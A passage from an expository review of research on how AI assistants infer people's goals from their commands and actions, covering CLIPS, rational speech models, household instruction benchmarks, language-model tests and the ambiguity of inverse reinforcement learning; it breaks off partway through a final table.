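Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that earlier work on cooperative inference used the observer's formula for agents who were part of the team. A second reason they give for avoiding the formula is that the assistant's actions come from its own policy, not from the joint policy in the person's head.

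*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem beyond CLIPS, in any program that learns to predict an expert's behaviour and then acts on its own predictions. In its smallest example, one box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the program learns from an expert who always knows which box to open. When the expert picks a box, the program can correctly infer that the prize is inside. When the program picks, it can only choose at random, but if it treats its own choice like the expert's, the probability it assigns to having found the prize rises to one. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. If the program instead treats its choice as an intervention, which gives no evidence about where the prize is, the probability stays at one half until the box is open.

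They conclude that an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves. In the maze, those effects include how the person responds. If the assistant stands still and the person waits beside a locked door, the waiting is the person's action, so the assistant should count it as evidence that the person wants the door open.

### What CLIPS added to its predecessor

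*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system from the same group. The system models an outside observer who watches a person and a robot in the maze, hears the person's instruction and guesses which gem the team is after. It already had the joint plan, the filter for salient actions and the language model that scores the words.

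Ying and colleagues point out that this design is odd, because a person who already shares a plan with the robot has no reason to announce it. They defend the assumption of a shared plan as a useful simplification, since the observer doesn't have to track what each team member believes about the other. The assumption also suits an assistant that sees itself as part of a team whose goal it doesn't yet know. They note in passing that such an assistant shouldn't draw conclusions from its own actions, a rule that CLIPS later built into its update.

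They tested the observer model on 20 short scenes and compared its guesses with those of 120 people, half of whom also saw the instructions. In one scene, a person says "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The person can reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is nearer to a red door. Before anyone had moved, both the participants and the model favoured the yellow and blue gems, which are nearer to the blue door. Across all the scenes, the model's average initial probability for the true goal was 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 without it. The participants' averages were 0.51 and 0.23.

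The model's guesses correlated at 0.97 with the average guesses of people who saw the instructions. The researchers chose the model's noise setting to fit these judgments, but the correlation stayed high over a wide range of settings. More importantly, the researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so although the model interprets such sentences much as bystanders do, the result can't show that people who actually wanted a gem would speak that way.

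The main difference between CLIPS and this model is how they treat omissions. In the earlier model, the speaker names every salient action the assistant has to perform. In the two-key example, a person with goal A would always ask for both keys, so "Get the red key" would nearly rule out A. In CLIPS, the speaker may leave out actions at random, so A keeps a probability of 1/4, which later evidence can raise. This lets CLIPS handle incomplete commands. In one maze problem, the person asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and the assistant fetches both.

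In the earlier model, the assistant can also learn from silence. A person speaks 95 percent of the time if their plan includes something to ask for and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't, so silence is 19 times as likely when they have nothing to ask for. In CLIPS the chance of speaking is the same for every plan, so the assistant learns nothing from silence.

The remaining additions come from making the assistant part of the scene. CLIPS has to choose actions as well as guess goals, and it can interpret several utterances in turn, such as "Can you get the plates?" followed by "Bring the bowls too!" In the maze, it is also uncertain how much the person minds doing different kinds of work.

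### What the researchers set by hand

CLIPS works out the probabilities itself, but the researchers decided in advance what it could assign probabilities to.

| Choice | Maze game | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | Four gems | 6 to 12 tasks, depending on the scenario |
| Salient actions | Picking up or handing over a key, unlocking a door | Grabbing an item |
| Properties a command can state | Colour | Type of item |
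| Most actions in one command (K) | 3 | 4 |
| Costs of actions | Four alternative sets | One set, in which every action costs 1 |
| Excluded commands | Those with more than two kinds of action, with only the speaker's own actions, or with one action that depends on another | Those that mention any action by the speaker |
| Example pairs for the language model | 18 | 12 |

In CLIPS, only the four sets of costs in the maze represent different views about what matters, as opposed to different end states. In all four, picking up a key costs the person 5 and the robot 1. The sets differ in whether unlocking a door costs the robot 1 or 5, and in whether the person's other actions, apart from waiting, cost 1 or 2. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues included them because people sometimes ask a robot to do work that they could have done more efficiently themselves. With a single set of costs, the assistant would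 have trouble explaining such a request, and might wrongly infer that the person had a different goal. CLIPS can therefore learn a little about the person's reward function from a command, but only by favouring one of the four sets that the researchers specified in advance.

The researchers based some of their choices on what they knew about the test problems. For example, they excluded household commands that mention the speaker's actions because none of their household problems contained one. This made the inference easier than it would be for an assistant that didn't know what kinds of sentence to expect.

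As with the routes to the door under uniform grounding, the probability of a command depends on how the modeler counts the possibilities. CLIPS replaces the names of particular objects with general descriptions and then deletes duplicate commands. Suppose a goal needs two red keys. The possible subsets are the first key, the second key and both, but the first two become the same command, "get a red key". The person asks for a single key 2/3 of the time if the three subsets are equally likely, but 1/2 of the time if the two distinct commands are equally likely.

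Salience is probably the most important of these choices, because an action outside the list can never appear in a command. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could learn salience from a collection of real instructions, or work out which actions best distinguish one plan from another. The lists of goals and commands are harder to do without, because CLIPS checks every entry, which they say becomes impractical when there are too many. Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025), reports that a related system for inferring goals and plans handles hundreds of possible goals by concentrating on a sample of promising hypotheses.

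Assistance games can be much larger than that if the assistant learns to predict goals instead of listing them. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant combines a neural network, which predicts the person's actions and the rewards, with a search through possible next moves. In simulations with a model of a human player, it cut the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 200 to 158, while the share of the house they completed rose from 71 to 80 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their human model to imitate players. They warn that models based on planning, in which they include the one in CLIPS, can differ significantly from how people behave. However, their assistant learns only from players' moves and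 the blocks they place or break. Players can't speak to it, so the result doesn't show how to handle a large range of commands.

### Random omissions and deliberate ones

The least realistic step in the model of speech is that the speaker mentions a random subset of the plan's actions. A person who needs both keys and thinks about the listener will notice that "Get the red key" could mislead, and will name the blue key or both. Ying and colleagues describe such a speaker, who considers which plans the listener might expect and then mentions the actions most distinctive of the real one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure leaves out some reasons a speaker might prefer one utterance to another.

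The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model lets us compare the two kinds of speaker. A literal listener who hears "Get the red key" gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each, while either of the other commands makes A certain. An RSA speaker with goal A therefore gives "Get the red key" a weight of (1/2)^α and each of the other commands a weight of 1. At α = 0 all three weights are equal, so the speaker chooses exactly as the random-subset speaker does. As α rises, the speaker favors informative commands more strongly, and the listener can conclude more when a command leaves out the blue key. The table uses the original penalties of 4 for a missing key and 1 for a needless one.

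| Assumed speaker | Probability of A after "Get the red key" | Keys fetched | Probability of A after the step as well | Keys fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset (α = 0) | 0.25 | Both | 0.57 | Both |
| Somewhat informative (α = 1) | 0.17 | Red | 0.44 | Both |
| More informative (α = 3) | 0.06 | Red | 0.19 | Red |
| Always names every key needed | 0 | Red | 0 | Red |

The words, the step and the costs are the same in every row. An assistant that expects random omissions treats the command as a hint that later behaviour can overrule, while one that expects careful speech treats it as nearly complete and may ignore a step that suggests a different plan.

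Because of the random subset, a person who wants only the red key can raise the probability of B from 0.5 to at most 0.75 by asking for it, however carefully they choose their words. A person with goal A might have made the same request. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) derives the same kind of limit for robots that learn from people's actions and assume that people act as if they were alone. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and each has one block left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. A person who wants the first shape will place a block at the side, but so might a person who wants the second, since its two blocks can be added in either order. If the robot initially gives the first shape a probability below 1/3, it will complete the second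 whichever move the person makes.

The ceiling no longer applies if the person signals on purpose and the robot expects it. A person who wants the second shape loses nothing by starting with the block on top, so starting with the side block can signal the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in games where everyone can signal their goal without giving anything up, one round of this reasoning is enough to identify the goal. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person and doesn't cover cases where the best signal for one goal is also the best signal for another.

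The two-key example fits this pattern, since mentioning the blue key also takes almost no effort. If everyone with goal A mentioned the blue key, "Get the red key" would mean the person had goal B. An assistant that relied on this would never bring a careful speaker an unneeded blue key, but it would leave anyone who needed the blue key and forgot to mention it at a locked door.

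## How much did commands reveal when this was tested?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the maze game and 25 in the simulated household. In a typical problem, the assistant watches a person take a few actions, hears a command, and then must infer the person's goal and help them reach it. The maze has four possible goals, one for each gem, and the household has 6 or 12, depending on the scenario. For example, someone setting the table might want one to four places laid, with plates alone, plates and cutlery, or plates, cutlery and bowls.

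The researchers also ran the program with the command hidden and with the actions hidden, to see what each kind of evidence contributed. For comparison, 100 people in the United States each judged 15 of the maze problems. They ticked every gem they thought the person was likely to want, then chose which keys the robot should pick up or which doors it should unlock.

### How probable the true goal became

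The table gives the average probability assigned to the person's true goal.

| Evidence | Maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Actions alone | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Command alone | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions and command | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Human raters, with both | 0.67 | Not tested |

In the maze, watching the person's actions alone gave the true goal a probability of 0.31. That is only 0.06 above chance, with a standard error of 0.04, so the difference could easily be noise. The command alone did far better. Actions were more useful when the assistant had also heard the command, adding 0.19 to the probability of the true goal. A few steps to the left fit several gems, and so does a request for a red key, but often only one gem fits both.

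Identifying one of four equally likely gems takes two bits of information. An increase from 0.25 to 0.55 corresponds to a gain of log₂(0.55/0.25), or about 1.1 bits, and an increase from 0.25 to 0.74 corresponds to about 1.6 bits. These are upper limits on the average gain per problem, because an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. So the command by itself supplied at most a little over half of the information the assistant needed to be certain.

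The household scores are lower, but the assistant had more goals to choose from there. The command alone raised the probability to 2.2 times chance in the maze and to between 2.2 and 4.4 times chance in the household, so the household commands were probably at least as informative.

No assistant could have scored 1 on these problems, because some of them don't contain enough evidence to tell the possible goals apart. For example, if the person has put out three plates and asks for the forks and knives, they may want only plates and cutlery for three, or they may be about to ask for bowls as well. Both goals are on the assistant's list.

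### Six problems from the maze

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate several ways a command can be unclear. In one problem, the person asks for the red key when there are three red keys. CLIPS inferred that the person wanted the yellow gem and picked up the red key needed to reach it. In another, the person asks the robot to unlock "this" door while standing equally close to two doors. Only the red gem was a likely goal, so CLIPS could infer which door the person meant.

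Here the command could refer to too many objects. In the problem where the person asks for one red key and needs two, the command is clear enough but incomplete, so a literal listener brings only one.

Another person said they would get a red key and asked the robot to unlock a blue door. CLIPS used the remark about the red key to choose the blue door that would let the person then use that key.

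In the remaining two problems, the person's goal stays uncertain. In one, a person asks for a yellow key while walking towards a red one, which leaves three of the four gems plausible. All three are on the left, as is one of the yellow keys, so CLIPS could choose a key without identifying the gem. In the other, which has two red doors, both CLIPS and the human raters favoured the door that led to both of the likely gems.

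### Helping without knowing the goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored the assistant's help separately from its guesses about goals. Precision is the share of the assistant's choices that were right, and recall is the share of the right choices that it made. Plan length is the number of steps the pair took to reach the goal, relative to the number taken with CLIPS.

| Assistant | Maze: precision / recall | Maze: plan length | Household: precision / recall | Household: plan length |
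|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, actions and command | 0.97 / 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 / 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CLIPS, command alone | 0.90 / 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.59 / 0.96 | 1.33 |
| CLIPS, actions alone | 0.43 / 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.61 / 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Literal listener | 0.65 / 0.54 | 1.55 | 0.64 / 0.70 | 1.48 |
| Human raters | 0.83 / 0.85 | – | – | – |

Given the command alone, the assistant assigned a probability of only 0.55 to the gem the person wanted, but 90 percent of the keys and doors it chose were right. A command reveals more about what to do next than about why the person wants it done. In the household test, the same assistant fetched nearly everything it should have, but about four in ten of its choices were wrong.

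The literal listener was tested on the same commands and did worse. It considered every command that someone could give in the current situation, used a language model to judge which ones the words expressed, and carried one out in the most efficient way. A version that picked any matching object at random did slightly worse still. The literal listener did not consider what plan would lead a person to say those words, and the gap between 0.65 and 0.90 roughly measures how much considering the plan helps. The measure is rough because the two assistants used different language models, and because the researchers simplified commands for the literal listener by cutting the speaker's own part, so "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" became "Can you get the blue key?" This made the command easier to interpret but removed a clue.

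The plan lengths need more caution because the literal listener stopped once it had carried out the command, and the person had to finish alone. Some of the extra steps would therefore have occurred even if it had understood the command perfectly. The person in these trials was also simulated, and was programmed to follow an efficient joint plan and to start working alone if the assistant seemed to be acting at random.

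All the assistants in the table stopped learning after the command, so that they had the same evidence as the raters. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let them keep watching, the one that never heard the command did much better. In the maze, its precision rose from 0.43 to 0.88 and its recall from 0.40 to 0.90, while its plans shrank from 1.68 to 1.15 times the length of those in the table's first row. In the household, its plans shrank from 1.30 to 1.03 times. Much of the command's value in these tests was therefore that it let the assistant learn sooner. The assistant could have learned most of the same things by watching for longer, but by then the person would have done more of the work.

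CLIPS itself made no mistakes in the maze when it kept watching. In the household, its average plan became 12 percent longer because of one problem in which it and the simulated person kept reacting to each other without making progress.

### What the scores depend on

The score of 0.55 reflects the particular commands tested, so it doesn't estimate how much ordinary commands reveal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the commands themselves, based on communication they had seen in exploratory studies, and deliberately varied how ambiguous or incomplete they were. Clearer commands would have produced a higher score. The researchers also allowed only one command per maze, because more information would have made the goal trivial to infer.

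The assistant also had a complete list of the person's possible goals. The person wanted one of four gems, so ruling out any gem made the others more likely. An assistant in a real kitchen has no complete list, and if its list omits the person's true goal, no command can raise that goal's probability above zero.

CLIPS's judgments correlated with the raters' average at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for the median rater, so CLIPS tracked the average more closely than most raters did. As with the earlier observer model, the raters were bystanders, so these results don't show whether CLIPS would agree with people who wanted a gem and chose their own words.

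An average of 0.74 also doesn't show how reliable the probabilities are, because it doesn't show how often CLIPS was right when it was confident. In the one maze where it inferred the wrong goal, the person had moved inefficiently toward the gem they wanted, and CLIPS confidently did the wrong thing.

### Requests that no reasoning can resolve

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) is a test with a much longer list of goals. A simulated person works on a household task in a text-only house with more than 200 movable objects, then stops and asks a robot for help. In one example, the person takes fruit out of the fridge, puts it on the countertop and says, "Can you hand me that one on the table please?" They want the knife so they can slice the fruit. The tasks come from 69 templates, which can produce more than 300,000 different goals.

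The simulated person chooses words with the Rational Speech Acts model, balancing clarity against effort. This let Wan and colleagues sort the requests by what a listener would need in order to resolve them:

1. The words alone identify what the person wants.
2. The words are ambiguous, but knowing the person's goal resolves them.
3. The listener must also consider why the person chose those words.
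4. Several possibilities remain even after all of that, so the robot needs more information.

A later paper gives an example of level 3. Books are all over the room, but the only coat is on the sofa, and either a book or the coat would be useful. Someone who asks "Could you pass that from the sofa?" probably wants a book, because they wouldn't need to say where the only coat was.

When people played the robot and could see every object, they succeeded on 92, 80, 36 and 16 percent of requests at levels 1 to 4. Each level had only 25 attempts, but the drop after level 2 is far too large to be due to chance.

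Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the level 3 requests were impossible too. The simulated person chose words for a listener who already knew the goal, but the robot had to infer the goal from a few actions, so the person sometimes said too little. Real speakers who overestimate how much their listener knows would have the same problem.

In the original test, someone packing fruit and a drink for a picnic might have handled only fruit before asking for help, which left the robot to guess between milk and juice. A second version reduced this problem by using fewer kinds of goal and choosing more carefully when to interrupt the person. People's success rates rose to 100, 80, 40 and 30 percent. About 68 percent of its requests are at level 2 and fewer than 5 percent at level 4. Those shares depend on how the researchers set up the simulated speaker, so they don't show how often real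 requests are impossible to resolve.

### Inferring the intention first

The later paper, *Infer Human’s Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), used this second version to test whether a model does better when it must decide what the person means before planning any actions. In the example above, the model would first settle on a particular book on the sofa, then work out how to deliver it.

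They tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose language model, and with small models of about five million parameters that they trained from scratch on the task. The table shows the percentage of requests each model completed in one attempt. It also includes a hand-written rule that predicts the person wants another object of the kind they have been handling.

| Level | People | Same-kind rule | GPT-4 Turbo, acting directly | GPT-4 Turbo, intention first | Small model, acting directly | Small model, intention first |
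|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 80 | 78 | 89 |
| 2 | 80 | 64 | 25 | 36 | 55 | 74 |
| 3 | 40 | 39 | 13 | 18 | 36 | 52 |
| 4 | 30 | 29 | 9 | 17 | 38 | 43 |

Inferring the intention first helped both kinds of model with every kind of ambiguous request. The small model's success rate averaged 64.5 percent across the four levels. When it also had to predict the wider task, such as putting all the books in a box, its success rate rose to 51 percent at level 4 but fell to 72 percent at level 1.

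The small model completed half of the level 4 requests, even though no reasoning can resolve them. It had trained on episodes from the same simulator, so it had learned what these simulated people tend to want. This gave it a better prior than the human participants, who read the same words without that training and completed 30 percent. The model's extra success therefore came from knowledge of the speakers, and it would disappear with speakers who had different habits.

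The same-kind rule matched people's scores almost exactly at levels 3 and 4, although it relies on nothing subtler than the fact that someone has been moving books. People's success at those levels is therefore weak evidence that they were reasoning about the choice of words.

Success rates also depend on both how well a model understands a request and how well it carries it out. The small model picked the right object 76.5 percent of the time at level 3 and 68.1 percent at level 4, well above the share of requests it completed. Among GPT-4 Turbo's failures at level 2, Wan and colleagues classed 36 percent as planning errors and 31 percent as mistaken intentions. In another 23 percent, it handed over something that was already where it belonged. GPT-4 Turbo did well only after the researchers removed most of the irrelevant objects, which suggests that those objects caused as much difficulty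 as the wording.

### Language models in the maze

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had also tested a language model on their own puzzles. They showed GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, a picture of each maze along with the instructions they had given the human raters. Its score for the true gem was 0.29, close to chance, and its choices of keys and doors had a precision of 0.39. Much of the problem was that it misread the pictures. It made up labels for objects and failed to notice which gems were behind which doors. The model was a preview from November 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

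*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) removed the eyesight problem by describing the mazes in text. It adapted 16 of the CLIPS mazes into 20 scenarios, with 8 clear commands, 6 incomplete ones and 6 ambiguous ones. Three language models and 52 students had to say which gem the person wanted and plan how to help. Each student worked through 10 scenarios.

The researchers gave each model two kinds of prompt. One explained the game and walked through two problems, which is roughly what the students received. The other contained seven worked examples with the reasoning spelled out, plus extra rules, including one to infer the desired gem even when the command was unclear. The table shows how often each model identified the right goal.

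| | Two walkthroughs | Seven worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | Not tested |

As Saad and colleagues conclude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed comparably to people when they had the worked examples, but the models then had more help than the students did. With similar information, both models did much worse than the students. The set of scenarios is also small, and GPT-4o's lead over DeepSeek-R1 in the right-hand column is only one scenario.

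With the shorter prompt, the models made errors like those of a literal listener. When a person asked, "Can you unlock this red door?" and a blue door also stood between them and the gem, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 often treated unlocking the red door as the whole job. The students also made mistakes. In the scenario they found hardest, the person walks towards a blue key and says, "Can you go get the red key?" There are two red keys, one of them locked behind a blue door. Only 56 percent of the students inferred the right goal. Some tried to get the locked key, and others considered only the gems behind a single red door.

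The models also had to say whether each command was clear, and they made the opposite mistake. With the worked examples, GPT-4o recognised all 12 unclear commands but also labelled 5 of the 8 clear ones as unclear. With the shorter prompt, it labelled all 20 as unclear. These counts are calculated from the published precision and recall. A model that labels every command unclear can score well when most of the test commands are unclear, but its labels don't help an assistant decide when to act on a command as stated.

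### Building the list of goals

In most of these tests, researchers defined the possible goals in advance. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) automated that step with LIRAS, a system that uses a language model to turn a written description and a series of images into a formal model of the situation, including what the person might want. LIRAS then infers the person's goal by inverse planning, as CLIPS does.

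On mazes with a person and an assistant, LIRAS's judgments correlated with people's at 0.78. OpenAI's o3, working directly from the images and the description, reached 0.81, and GPT-4o reached 0.36. The judgments of two random halves of the human participants correlated at 0.73, so LIRAS and o3 both agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. By 2025, a general-purpose model could do the kind of puzzle that GPT-4V had failed.

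LIRAS did better than o3 with an unfamiliar rule. In a single-player version where one key could open any number of doors of its colour, LIRAS's correlation was 0.75 and o3's was 0.52. LIRAS still needs a description that lists the available actions, and it reads its mazes one square at a time, which wouldn't work in a real kitchen.

The language in this study explains the rules of the game, and the system infers goals only from the players' actions. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) also used a language model to propose what a person might want, but tested the idea on a person's movements between restaurants, without any commands. Neither study therefore measured how much a command reveals to an assistant that has to draw up its own list of goals.

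## What can a command of this kind not reveal?

Given the request "Could you get the forks and knives?", CLIPS can produce a complete plan, including every step across the floor, but very little of that plan can have come from the sentence. CLIPS assumes that the person's policy yields a list of salient actions, that a few of those actions make up the command, and that the command determines how likely each wording is. These assumptions limit how much the words can reveal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't work out that limit, so the derivation here is original, and it applies only to speakers who fit their model.

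### Forty-one commands

The language model that scores the person's words receives nothing about the policy except the command, so the words can't carry more information about the policy than the command does. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. In a chain where each stage depends only on the one before it, each step can lose information about the first stage but can't add any.

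Suppose a person can name six actions, and a command contains at most three of them. There are 6 commands with one action, 15 with two and 20 with three, for a total of 41. On average, a command therefore provides at most log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits. A single command can provide more, but only if people rarely give it. In the household, where a command can contain up to four actions, the same six actions allow 56 commands, and the maximum average is about 5.8 bits.

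The real ceiling is lower because CLIPS excludes some combinations and describes keys only by colour. If the six actions are picking up three red keys and three blue ones, there are only nine distinct commands, ignoring order, so the ceiling is 3.2 bits.

That is still enough to pick out one of four gems, which takes two bits. But ten independent two-way choices about how to do a job, such as which side of the table to walk round and whether to shut the drawer, make 1,024 possible policies. If all of them are equally likely, identifying one takes 10 bits, and a command leaves at least 4.6 of them unknown on average.

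### Plans that no command can tell apart

Counting commands shows how much is missing but not what. For that, compare two policies that produce the same salient actions with the same probabilities. They must also produce the same commands with the same probabilities, and therefore the same words. When the assistant applies Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds between the two policies by

P(words | first policy) / P(words | second policy) = 1

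so their relative odds stay exactly where they were, whatever the person says.

In the household model, only grabbing an item is salient. Suppose the helper assigns probabilities of 0.35 to laying the table by walking across a rug, 0.15 to laying it by walking round the rug, and 0.5 to serving drinks, which needs only glasses. A request for forks and knives rules out the drinks, so the other two probabilities rise to 0.70 and 0.30. The odds between them are still 7 to 3, so the helper has learned what to fetch but nothing about whether to avoid the rug.

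The same applies to the manner of doing the job, such as speed, noise or gentleness, and to side effects, since knocking over a vase isn't on the list of salient actions. The command also leaves out most plans for unexpected events, because it summarises one imagined run of the policy. What the person would want if a fork turned out to be dirty has no effect on the command unless that run includes a dirty fork. Two plans that differ only in which red key they use produce the same command, because a command can mention a key's colour but not its position.

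Adding detail to the command doesn't solve this problem. If the person asks the helper to fetch the forks quietly, the word "quietly" is equally probable under a quiet plan and a noisy one, because no command in the model contains it.

This limitation has one advantage. CLIPS assumes a speaker who never mentions the rug, so unlike the assistant in the reward-rational example, it can't mistake silence about the rug for indifference to it.

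### Prohibitions and silence

A CLIPS command consists of actions and the properties and types of the objects involved. It can't express a prohibition, because it has no negation and the speaker in the model chooses among things the plan includes, not things it leaves out.

Real people can still say "Don't unlock the red door". CLIPS would compare that sentence with each command on its list, and the best match might well be the command to unlock the red door, because it accounts for most of the words. Suppose the language model gives the sentence a probability of one in a billion after that command and one in a trillion after any other. Only the ratio matters, however small the probabilities are, and it favours the command to unlock the door by a thousand to one. The test problems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe include no prohibitions, so their results don't show how often this would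 happen.

Other Bayesian models can handle prohibitions. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go over the water". In their model, this sentence corresponds to every trajectory that avoids the water, and hearing it raises the probability of reward functions that penalise crossing water.

Doing nothing can also count as a choice. If a person could switch a robot off and doesn't, the robot can infer something about what that person wants. CLIPS assumes a fixed chance that the person will speak, so it infers nothing when the person watches it step onto the rug and keeps quiet.

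The rug example shows how much difference this makes. A rug-protector values crossing the rug at 0 and staying put at 1, while a hurried person values crossing at 2 and staying put at 0. Suppose the assistant heads for the rug, and the person can either switch it off, which has the same result as staying put, or do nothing and let it carry on. With β = 1, a rug-protector does nothing 27 percent of the time and a hurried person 88 percent of the time. If the person does nothing, the probability that they are a rug-protector falls from 0.5 to 0.23.

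That inference is sensible if the person is watching with the switch in reach, but it is a mistake if they have left the room. In that case, CLIPS's policy of learning nothing from silence is better.

### Where the rest of the plan comes from

CLIPS's planner still has to choose a route, and it does so using penalties that the researchers set. In the household, a step on the rug has the same penalty as a step on the floor.

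Suppose crossing the rug takes four steps and going round it takes six. With β = 1, the assumed odds where the routes split are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of crossing. If crossing the rug carried an extra penalty of 3, the odds would be about 2.7 to 1 in favour of going round. The person's words would be the same in both cases, so the route depends on the assumed penalty.

This works well when the assistant correctly assumes how much the person minds each action. Most people do want their forks brought by a short route, and a listener who can plan spares them the tedium of saying so. CLIPS earned its excellent scores in such a setting, a maze where the simulated person wanted only to reach a gem efficiently.

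If the costs are wrong, nothing the person says can correct them, because none of the hypotheses includes a concern for the rug. Watching the person doesn't help much either. Someone who always walks round the rug takes a longer route than the model predicts. The household version has only one set of costs, so CLIPS can account for the detour only by lowering its estimate of β, which would mean treating the person's care as poor planning.

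### Would a larger vocabulary help?

As one remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning which actions are salient, for instance from real instructions. They also suggest replacing the list of commands with a grammar, which could generate far more commands, including some that use "not" or "quietly".

Either change would let a command carry more information. With twelve nameable actions instead of six, there would be 298 possible commands of up to three actions, so each could carry up to 8.2 bits. With a grammar that sets no limit on length, the number of possible commands would be infinite, and the limit would be how much people bother to say.

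That constraint is serious, because a collection of instructions shows which actions people mention, and hardly anyone asking for forks mentions the vase on the way. A larger vocabulary also changes what can be inferred from an omission. Suppose "go round the rug" joins the salient actions, and the speaker still names a random non-empty subset of the salient actions they want. Someone who wants the helper to fetch forks and knives and go round the rug has seven possible commands, so they say only "get the forks and knives" one time in seven, compared with one time in three for someone who doesn't mind about the rug. Hearing that command therefore lowers the probability that the person cares about the rug from 0.5 to 0.3.

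If people mention the rug as often as the assistant assumes, the assistant has learned something true. But people may not mention it because they take it for granted that nobody walks on the rug. In that case the assistant would have done better with the smaller vocabulary, because its belief about the rug would not have changed.

Prohibitions are even harder to model, because a plan contains only a few actions to choose from, while there is no limit to what an assistant shouldn't do. A realistic speaker model would have to predict which of those things a person would think to rule out, which depends on the mistakes the person expects the assistant to make.

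### One policy, many reward functions

An assistant that knew the person's intended policy in full would know what to do in every situation the policy covers, but it still wouldn't know what the person values.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to recover a reward function from behaviour. They assumed that the behaviour was optimal and, in the simplest case, that the observer knew the entire policy. Even then, many reward functions make the same policy optimal. One of them gives everything a reward of zero, which makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes trivial answers such as the zero reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen function is the true one.

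Less silly answers remain. In an invented example, a helper can carry cutlery from the kitchen to the dining table through the study or through the hall, and the person always wants it to use the hall. Two reward functions fit:

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the study | −2 | +3 |
| Go from the study to the dining table | 0 | −5 |
| Go through the hall to the dining table | −1 | −1 |
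| Total by the study | −2 | −2 |
| Total by the hall | −1 | −1 |

The two functions give identical totals, so the choice of route can't distinguish them as long as every trip ends at the dining table. Mistakes can't distinguish them either, because a person who sometimes picks the worse route would do so equally often under both.

Now somebody puts a second table in the study, and the cutlery can go on either table. Under the first function, the hall is still better, with a reward of −1 compared with −2 for the study. Under the second, the helper should go into the study and leave the cutlery there, for a reward of +3.

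Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general way to change the rewards without changing the best policy. Each state is assigned any number. The new reward for each step is the old reward plus the number for the state it leads to (discounted, if later rewards count for less) minus the number for the state it leaves. This works because the additions cancel over the course of a trip. The second column above comes from assigning 5 to the study and 0 everywhere else. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this ambiguity remains however much data the observer collects in the same environment.

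*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that watching someone in two environments that work differently enough can determine their reward function, apart from a constant that affects no decisions. In the example, seeing where the person wants the cutlery when there are two tables would resolve the ambiguity. But the result assumes a particular model of how the person chooses, and a single command concerns only one environment.

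Another way is to assume more at the start, for instance that the reward depends on a few known features, or that one action in each state has a known reward. CLIPS assumes a great deal by considering only a short list of possible costs. Rawat and Rust call assuming a known reward "far from innocuous", because a model that assumes the wrong reward can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict behaviour in a new setting.

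A third reply is that an assistant often doesn't need the true reward function. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24 percent. They also cite proofs that some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward function that fits the data. The ambiguity therefore matters little when an assistant does familiar jobs in a familiar house, but much more when it applies its conclusions in a different one.

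### Preference or mistake?

Many of these methods assume that the observer knows how people err. If someone occasionally picks their second choice, an observer can infer that it is nearly as good as the first, but only if the observer knows how often people make mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who knows only that the agent's average losses, compared with the best policy, shrink towards zero as it learns. In general, such an observer can work out the agent's preferred action in each state but nothing more about its preferences. A helper with only this knowledge wouldn't know what to do when the preferred action was unavailable.

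Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop even that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

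So a person's request for forks fits all of these descriptions:

| What the person values | How they plan |
|---|---|
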